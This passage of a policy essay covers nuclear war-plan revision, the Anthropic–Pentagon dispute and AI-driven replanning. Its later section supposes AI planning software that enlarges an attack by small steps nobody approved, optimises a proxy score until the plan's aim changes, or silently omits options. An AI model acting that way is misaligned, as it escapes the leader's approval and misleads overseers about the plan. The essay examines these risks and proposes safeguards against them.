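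By his account and others', Soviet leaders would first activate the system during a crisis. Sensors would then watch for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, using signs such as light, radiation and ground shocks. If they detected explosions and the links to the military leadership were dead, authority would pass to the crew, who could fire command rockets. These rockets would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

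Yarynich thought Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely, because a leader with a doubtful warning could activate it and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack proved real. Winnefeld's "decide under attack" is meant to relieve an American president of the same pressure to launch on a doubtful warning. But Soviet leaders kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an enemy who did not know it existed.

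In Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, the crew would control only the decision to fire. Sensors would assess the situation, and planners had already written the only available option. The crew would have no information about the war except what the system showed them, and no one to ask. Perimeter would still comply with the US–China statement, because people would control the decision to fire.

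Much of this rests on the memories of a few insiders. Their accounts do not establish whether the crew could have refused to fire or had orders to do so once the conditions were met, or whether Soviet leaders ever activated the system in earnest. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. It is not publicly known how the system works today or whether it includes any AI.

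### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to reserve some decisions for people through its contract with the Pentagon. It refused to let the Pentagon use the models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of American citizens. The Pentagon wanted terms that allowed all lawful uses. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, summoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to a meeting that senior officials described as an ultimatum. If the company didn't accept those terms, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk. That penalty, normally meant for foreign adversaries, could shut Anthropic out of defence work.

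On 27 February the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) calls this a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The decision alone does not show that, because a government can refuse to let a supplier set limits without intending to do what the supplier forbids. Human Rights Watch also campaigns for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons.

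There is a good argument for each position. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither chose Anthropic's management. A commander also needs to know that a tool will work when she needs it. But a promise to stay within the law protects people only as much as the law does. Section 1638 protects only the execution of a nuclear order, and a president can have the directive on autonomous weapons rewritten, as Trump did that year. The company that trained a model may also know better than its customers when the model is too unreliable to act alone.

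Neither side's terms would have prevented the Pentagon from using a model to write a commander's options. Much like the governments' promises, Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons concerned who makes the final decision to attack. A staff could have fully complied with the ban and still given a general three plans that a model had chosen from three hundred.

### What a supplier's terms can add

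A supplier can make it harder for a government to drop a safeguard unnoticed. A president can change an internal policy in private, but a company that refuses new terms may cause a public argument, as Anthropic did. This works only while the company is willing to lose the business and its competitors won't accept the terms it refused. A supplier may also be unable to see how a customer uses its model on a classified network, so it could learn of a breach long afterwards or never.

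Limits that a supplier builds into a model apply whether or not anyone is watching, but they can also take control away from the leader. If the model refuses to help plan a certain kind of strike, or omits it without saying so, the supplier is helping to determine which options the leader sees. Park's study of business recommendations suggests that a customer may be unable to reverse such a limit with instructions. A leader who discovers the limit during a crisis has lost time as well as an option, so a staff needs to find out in advance what the model will refuse and have another way to do that work.

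Less dramatic terms might help a leader more. A supplier could agree to announce every change to the model before it takes effect, keep a record of the options the software discarded, and let the customer's testers look for plans the software never proposes. These terms would help a president's staff find out what had shaped the list of options before she had to choose from it, if someone there had the time and standing to look. They would not restrict what she may order.

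## How long-term plans are revised

A president may approve a war plan in January and have to use it in November, after planners have altered it many times. Most of these changes will be routine, but a few may alter what the country would be fighting for.

### Means, assumptions and aims

A revision can change a plan's means or its aim, or respond to a failed assumption. Suppose a Cold War plan sends a bomber to destroy an airfield in Poland so that enemy aircraft can't support an invasion of West Germany. Assigning the target to a submarine's missile instead changes the means. If Poland leaves the enemy alliance, an assumption has failed and the strike may no longer have a purpose. The aim changes if the president decides that the first strikes should persuade the enemy to stop, rather than disarm him as the old plan intended.

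A sensible rule would let planners change the means within set limits, require whoever assesses the situation to report a failed assumption, and let only the leader change the aim. American policy has left the choice of aims to the leader since at least 1980, when *Presidential Directive/NSC-59* (Carter, 1980) required the forces to be able to pursue objectives selected by the National Command Authorities (the president and the defence secretary) "at that time".

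It isn't always obvious which kind of change someone is making. According to the National Security Archive (2018), the 1964 war plan required a 95 percent level of damage for its most important targets. If each weapon has a 70 percent chance of destroying a target and weapons fail independently, two weapons have a 91 percent chance and three have a 97 percent chance. A planner who raises the requirement from 90 to 95 percent therefore adds a third weapon to every such target. This makes the attack 50 percent larger and an enemy less likely to see it as limited, even though the change looks like a technical adjustment to the means.

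### Four attempts to change the nuclear war plan

Between 1961 and 1991, American officials made four major attempts to change the nuclear war plan.

| Attempt | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNamara's revision | March 1961 | New plan in force, August 1962 | 17 months |
| Nixon's limited options | July 1969 | New plan in force, early 1976 | About 6½ years |
| Carter's directive (PD-59) | March 1977 | Directive signed, July 1980 | 40 months |
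| Target review | 1989 | Cuts to the target list, 1991 | 2 years |

Before the first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) for nuclear war took effect, Robert McNamara told the Joint Chiefs to review the planning. His department wanted to be able to hold forces in reserve, spare cities and government centres, and leave out whole countries. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) records that the commanders agreed on the need for more flexibility but warned that the forces could not yet spare cities. General Thomas Power, who ran both Strategic Air Command and the planning staff, thought the old guidance was good enough. In July 1961 he offered to start the next plan with it if new guidance did not arrive by August, and the new guidance reached him on 30 October.

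The planners then spent eight months building the five options. They started from an inventory of some 12,000 sites, picked out the important ones, and grouped neighbouring sites around shared aiming points. For each flight they chose a target, worked out a route past the defences and estimated the bomber's chance of getting through. If the chance was too low, they tried again. The options involved 1,712 aircraft, and a bomber could have a different target under each option. The National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* explains that the planners also drew up timing sheets so that no weapon would destroy another on the way. Changing one strike could therefore mean rechecking several others.

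McNamara accepted the plan without revision and praised the staff. It formally met his requests, including one for an option to attack only nuclear forces. But the guidance required planners to favour the option of attacking everything whenever options needed the same forces. The option of answering a Soviet launch by striking only nuclear forces had the lowest priority, and Lemnitzer doubted that anyone would ever use it. The new plan had 3,419 weapons when it took effect, slightly more than the old one. Strategic Air Command counted as many as 4,000 possible courses of action but admitted that the communications needed to control them would probably not survive an attack.

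The planners also failed to meet the limits on fallout in friendly and neutral countries. They reduced the size of some weapons and raised the height of some explosions, but in some cases the doses were still too high. The Chiefs told them to keep trying and had another staff re-examine the limits.

Testing the plan's assumptions became harder too. In 1961 the Navy simulated the first SIOP with the help of civilian organisations. Power called the simulation's assumptions unrealistic and complained that it might have exposed secrets. He stopped his own staff's manual war games, had the information destroyed, and asked the Chiefs to stop other commands from running games that involved his forces. The Chiefs later let commanders test the parts of a plan that concerned them, but barred civilian contractors from games of current plans.

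### The limited options of 1974

Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, heard their first briefing on the SIOP, the US nuclear war plan, a week after the inauguration in January 1969. Both thought its options were too destructive to be believable in a crisis. *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options* (Burr, 2005) covers the seven years between that briefing and a new plan. Kissinger asked for a study in July 1969. The Joint Chiefs had already reported that the plan was fine and that changing it would weaken it. Kissinger visited Strategic Air Command in March 1970 to learn more, but its commander reported afterwards that briefers had deliberately not gone into "certain aspects of the SIOP".

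The five options gave little choice. In 1971, the smallest attack would have used about three-quarters as many weapons as the largest. The smallest would have used some 3,200 weapons against 1,700 sites, almost two per site. The largest would have used about 4,200 against 6,500 sites, some of which were close enough together to share a weapon.

Progress came after Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, set up a panel under John Foster in 1972. The panel proposed options much smaller than any in the SIOP. In August 1973 a general told Kissinger that writing them would take up to two years. Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242) in January 1974. The memorandum changed the aim as well as the means, because the limited options were meant to end a war early on acceptable terms. James Schlesinger, by then defence secretary, told the public that the country needed options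 "other than suicide or surrender", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options* (2006). The first SIOP written under the new guidance took effect in early 1976.

The options planners offered were still very large. In 1974 the Joint Chiefs gave Kissinger a plan for a "limited" response to a Soviet invasion of Iran, which called for firing 200 nuclear weapons at the southern Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor's *‘The Bomb’ offers a chilling reminder of the dangerous futility*, a review of Fred Kaplan's book, reports that Kissinger screamed, "Are you out of your minds?" Three years later, in *Our Nuclear War Doctrine*, Brzezinski told President Carter that the options short of a full response "remain massive".

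The planners had reasons to resist the new limited options. The head of Strategic Air Command doubted in 1973 that Soviet leaders would see an attack of more than a few missiles as limited. In a 1974 study, the CIA judged that Soviet leaders were less likely to adopt limited strikes between continents than in regional wars. State Department staff worried that the new options would make American leaders overconfident about controlling a nuclear war. The survey on Iran described earlier offers some evidence for a related worry, since support for nuclear use rose in one group when a smaller strike became available.

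Keith Payne (not the Kenneth Payne who ran the crisis games) and Costlow (2023) take a more favourable view, arguing that NSDM-242 set the direction every later administration accepted. This is compatible with Brzezinski's complaint, since an aim can last for decades while the plans fall short of it.

Planners changed the means often. A Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff history of January 1975 to September 1978 covers four versions of the SIOP, roughly one a year. But frequent revision does not show that a plan is moving towards what a leader wants. According to a memo to Carter in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume IV, National Security Policy*, the process lacked repeated contact between the country's leaders and the planners.

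### Carter's directive and the officials left out

Carter's staff wanted plans that could be written during a war. The National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) describes their "look-shoot-look" method of finding a target with new intelligence systems, striking it, and looking again before deciding what to do next. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, thought that prepared options could never anticipate a real crisis and hoped to get rid of the SIOP. He kept a section on prepared options in the directive so as not to "shock the SIOP people". Harold Brown, the defence secretary, also insisted on a prepared option for launch on warning, which Odom and a colleague considered very dangerous.

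Carter signed the directive in July 1980. It called for staff who could write operational plans "on short notice" from the latest intelligence. One official working on the accompanying guidance had asked how many options a president could be expected to understand, and had proposed a study of the question. The Reagan administration replaced the directive in October 1981. Odom later wrote that the new directive kept the general aims of Carter's, but that little of consequence was done to carry it out. Odom was assessing what became of his own work, and many of the records are still secret.

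Carter's staff also drafted the directive without properly checking one of its assumptions, that Soviet leaders thought a nuclear war could be won. The State Department was supposed to know what Soviet leaders believed, but Brzezinski kept it out of the drafting on the grounds that targeting was a matter for the Pentagon. Edmund Muskie, the secretary of state, learned of the directive from the newspapers. A few weeks after Carter signed it, Muskie's adviser on Soviet affairs, Marshall Shulman, objected that officials might be giving Soviet military writings too much weight. Research since the Cold War suggests that Shulman was right.

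### The target review of 1989–1991

The last attempt to revise the U.S. nuclear war plan began with its targets. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* reports that the plan assigned about 12,000 weapons to some 8,500 targets, an average of 1.4 each. A two-year review removed about 20 percent or more of the targets. About 1,000 of those removed were in Eastern Europe, where the governments were no longer enemies and most Soviet forces had left. Others, such as unmanned backup command posts and reserve airstrips, had been doubtful targets from the start. The reviewers also changed rules that assigned four or more weapons to some targets.

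Later counts of the targets removed are higher. *The Phoenix Study*, a Nautilus Institute web page about a 1991 Strategic Air Command review, gives 2,500. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported a cut of more than a third since 1989, or over 2,800 of the original 8,500. The cuts may have continued after the first report. Assigning several weapons to each aiming point remained normal in some planning. *The Phoenix Study* cites a 1991 example with 20 warheads for eight aiming points.

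Sources disagree about who deserves credit for the review. The 1991 newspaper report says military leaders asked for it because the forces had "grown almost mindlessly". The Arms Control Association's review of Kaplan's book credits Frank Miller and a group of Pentagon civilians. Both could be right, because the newspaper also reports that a small team of senior civilians carried out the review. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, was willing to approve it and spent time learning the issues. General Lee Butler had pushed for reform while serving on the Joint Staff, and in 1991 he took over Strategic Air Command, where he promised to examine every proposed target and every weapon aimed at it.

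This review probably changed more than the earlier attempts because people outside the planning staff looked at individual targets. The National Security Archive (2020) points out that from the 1960s to the 1980s presidents tried to guide the planning, but civilians did not scrutinise the officers who prepared the SIOP. Civilian scrutiny was still limited in 1991, when the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, could not see the policy documents or the details of the targets. But the end of the Cold War also made the cuts much easier, and a review that found the same unmanned command posts in 1983 might not have led to any.

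### Prepared options and adaptive planning today

American planners now combine both approaches. According to the National Security Archive, directives from George W. Bush's administration called for prepared options for particular adversaries and scenarios, and for the ability to develop new ones quickly. Adaptive planning means changing a prepared plan or making a new one to fit the situation. It requires working communications and time for people to check the result.

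Chambers and colleagues propose starting adaptive planning when intelligence first suggests an adversary may be about to act, instead of waiting for an attack. They also recommend deciding in advance what information leaders would need after a nuclear strike and how soon. Both ideas require someone to choose the warning signs before the crisis.

### Assumption-based planning

James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, developed a method for choosing such signs while helping the US Army plan at the end of the Cold War. Dewar described it in a 2002 book, *Assumption-Based Planning*.

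Planners begin by listing the plan's assumptions, which are the things that must be true for it to work, including any that nobody has written down. One way to find unwritten assumptions is to ask why each action in the plan seems necessary. The planners then look for assumptions that are both load-bearing, meaning their failure would force a major change in the plan, and vulnerable, meaning they could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime. For each such assumption, they choose signposts, which are indicators to watch. They also look for shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

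Suppose a country has a ten-year plan to defend a distant ally by sending an armoured brigade by sea, which takes 30 days. The plan depends on at least 30 days' warning of an attack, a port that can unload tanks, and an ally that still wants the brigade. General Sara Holm, who is in charge of the plan, may change how the ally is defended, but only the prime minister may change the aim of defending it.

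| Assumption | Signpost | Trigger | What Holm must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30 days' warning | Warning time in the yearly intelligence estimate | 36 days or less | Order equipment depots in the ally's territory |
| The port can unload tanks | Time taken in the yearly exercise | More than 4 days, twice running | Switch to the second port |
| The ally wants the brigade | Its government's position on the defence agreement | Notice that it may withdraw | Pause new spending and ask the prime minister for a decision within 30 days |

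Paying to deepen the first port would be a shaping action, and keeping a contract with the second would be a hedge. A **trigger** is the value of a signpost at which someone must reconsider the plan. If a signpost reaches its trigger and Holm does nothing, she should have to write down why. Otherwise people can keep collecting the figures without anyone acting on them.

This method would have suited the planned strikes on Eastern Europe. The plan assumed that those governments would fight on the Soviet side, and a signpost such as the withdrawal of Soviet troops could have prompted a review of all the targets at once. The method would have helped less with Carter's directive, which treated the Soviet belief in victory as an intelligence finding. People rarely set a signpost for something they think they know, so somebody outside the team should help write the list of signposts.

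### Adaptive policy pathways

Marjolijn Haasnoot and her colleagues (2013) designed a related method, *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, for problems such as managing water in the Netherlands as the climate changes. Planners using this method plan a sequence of actions and prepare the later ones before knowing whether they will be needed.

Planners state the aim and list possible actions. They test each action under different futures to find its **tipping point**, the conditions in which it no longer achieves the aim. A dike, for example, works until the sea rises past a certain level. Actions reach their tipping points at different dates in different futures, so each has a range of expiry dates. The planners then map which actions can follow which. They pick a first action that keeps good later options open, add signposts and triggers, and monitor them.

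In Holm's plan, sending the brigade by sea fails when warning falls below 30 days. Depots would need only ten days' warning, since the soldiers could fly in and collect their tanks. A permanent garrison would need none, but it would cost more and might provoke the neighbour. Suppose the warning time is 45 days now and shrinks by three days a year. The sea route then works for five years. Depots take two years to build, so Holm must order them after three years, when warning is down to 36 days. This is why the trigger in the table is 36 and not 30:

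trigger = tipping point + (time needed to switch × yearly decline).

If, after the order, the warning time started to shrink by five days a year, Holm would have about 14 months left and the depots would be ten months late. A trigger of 40 days would give her enough time. Planners who are unsure about the rate should therefore set triggers early, as long as the next step is cheap to cancel. Holm could rent land for the depots now without committing the country to building them.

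The same reasoning applies to political delays. An official who needs two years to get a new plan approved must start two years before the old one fails. It is hard to measure how much either method improves results, because nobody can repeat the same ten years with a different plan. Both methods help only with changes that someone thought to watch for.

### When AI redrafts the plan continuously

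AI could make replanning far faster. Saltini and colleagues describe systems that would update and reorder nuclear targets as new intelligence arrives. If warning sensors detected a launch, for example, the software could quickly reprioritise the targets and other response options. There is no good public evidence on how well AI revises strategic plans over months or years, so the rest of this argument relies on reasoning.

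The main advantage of revising plans with software is that errors would be corrected sooner. On the day someone recorded that a command post was unmanned, software could flag every strike that depended on it. It could also list the plan's assumptions and search new reports for signs that any were wrong. Planners once needed months to retarget aircraft under five options. If software did this in an hour, they could no longer reject a president's request as too much work. With such software, Kissinger could have sent back the 200-weapon option and seen a smaller one the same afternoon.

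The main danger is drift. Suppose an AI revises an attack plan every week, and changes that enlarge the attack by less than 5 percent need no approval. Each week it enlarges the attack by 1 percent, for a good reason. Every change is well under the limit, but after a year the attack is 68 percent larger, and nobody has approved an attack of that size. A simple safeguard is to measure each change against the last version the leader approved as a whole, rather than last week's version. The total increase would then pass 5 percent in the fifth week, and the software would have to stop and request approval.

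Plans also drift when humans revise them. The Los Angeles Times reported that for decades the Pentagon expanded its target list to keep up with the production of warheads. But those changes took hundreds of people, some of whom objected. Software could make as many edits in a month, and each might come with a clear explanation that satisfied a busy reviewer.

Drift in a plan's aims would be harder to detect than growth in the size of an attack, because aims aren't measured in numbers. Suppose the aim is to make an attacker stop, but the software scores plans by how much of the attacker's army they destroy, because that is easier to calculate. Each revision will improve the score, and the plan will gradually become one for destroying the army. Perhaps nobody will notice until the attacker is ready to stop and the only plan left is to keep striking. One check would be to show the latest plan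 to a planner who hasn't seen the scoring rule and ask her to write down its aim. If her answer differs from the leader's aim, the plan has drifted.

Continuous revision also gives an adversary a way to change the plan. If tank movements in the north cause the software to shift forces there, an enemy who guesses this can move a few tanks, or decoys, and then attack in the south. A plan that changes only after a person has confirmed the reported movements is slower to adapt but harder to manipulate.

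Revisions can also leave the leader with outdated knowledge of the plan. A president who rehearsed with the March version may find in September that an option with the same name now hits different targets. Planners could avoid this by having the software revise a draft while the version in the president's handbook stays fixed until she approves a new one. They could update the handbook at set times, perhaps every three months, and include a page listing changes in means, assumptions and aims. Urgent corrections, such as removing a hospital from a target list, would go in at once.

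A workable division of authority would let the software change how a plan is carried out, within limits measured from the approved version. If an assumption failed, the software would report it to a named officer, who would decide what to do. The software could not edit the plan's aim or the rule for scoring plans. The scoring rule is included because anyone who can edit it can change the aim in practice without rewording it.

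### Anthropic's rewritten safety policy

Organisations also revise promises about their own future behaviour, and the person who wants to change such a promise is often the one it restrains. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. It comprehensively rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, the day of the Pentagon's ultimatum, although the reasons it gave concerned rival AI companies.

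The new version of Anthropic's safety policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself while competitors pressed ahead. If a careful company stops and less careful ones continue, the companies that take the fewest precautions may end up with the most powerful models.

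To critics, the change removed a limit when it was most likely to matter. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Another concern was the same problem as drift in a war plan. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told TIME he was concerned that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

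Anthropic argues, in effect, that it had to change its means because an assumption failed, but that its aim of reducing catastrophic risk stayed the same. That may be true, but competition between AI companies was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause is mainly useful when a company has strong reasons not to pause. Anthropic also decided for itself when the promise no longer applied. It could instead have stated at the start what its competitors would have to do for the promise to lapse, and who outside the company would confirm that they had done it. People relying on the promise would then have known how far they could trust it.

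### Deferring and time-limiting irreversible decisions

Keeping plans up to date will be harder if major decisions arrive close together. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. Governments might then have to decide on new weapons, the legal status of AI systems and the ownership of resources in space within a few years of one another. Their institutions would not speed up as much.

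Suppose a normal century brings 20 decisions that are hard to reverse, or one every five years. If a century of decisions were compressed into a decade, one would arrive every six months. If the first decision took as long as the search for limited nuclear options, about six and a half years, it would still be unsettled when the fourteenth arrived.

One response is to defer whatever can wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can be left until AI can help solve them, but argue that others can't, because the chance to influence them will have passed. Deferral also fails when one country waits and another takes an irreversible step, so some decisions can be deferred only by agreement between countries.

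When leaders can't wait, they can give a commitment an expiry date. Johnson's advisers didn't change the most dangerous provisions of Eisenhower's emergency instructions until 1968, about nine years after commanders received them. If the instructions had expired every two years, a president would have had to sign them again four times before 1968. He might have signed without reading them, but someone would have had to give him the document each time.

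Expiry dates can also end good commitments. When New START expired, its limits on American and Russian forces ended too. An opponent who dislikes an agreement can wait for it to expire. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a bad fallback gives power to whoever writes the proposal. An official drafting a renewal the night before a vital agreement lapses could therefore add almost anything to it.

What happens when a rule expires matters as much as the expiry date. A permission to do something irreversible, such as launching weapons without the president, should end unless someone renews it. A restraint on doing so should continue briefly on its old terms while people negotiate, so that nobody gains by stalling. An AI system's authority to revise a plan is a permission, and could expire every few months. If nobody had time to review its changes, people would go back to the last version the leader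 had approved.
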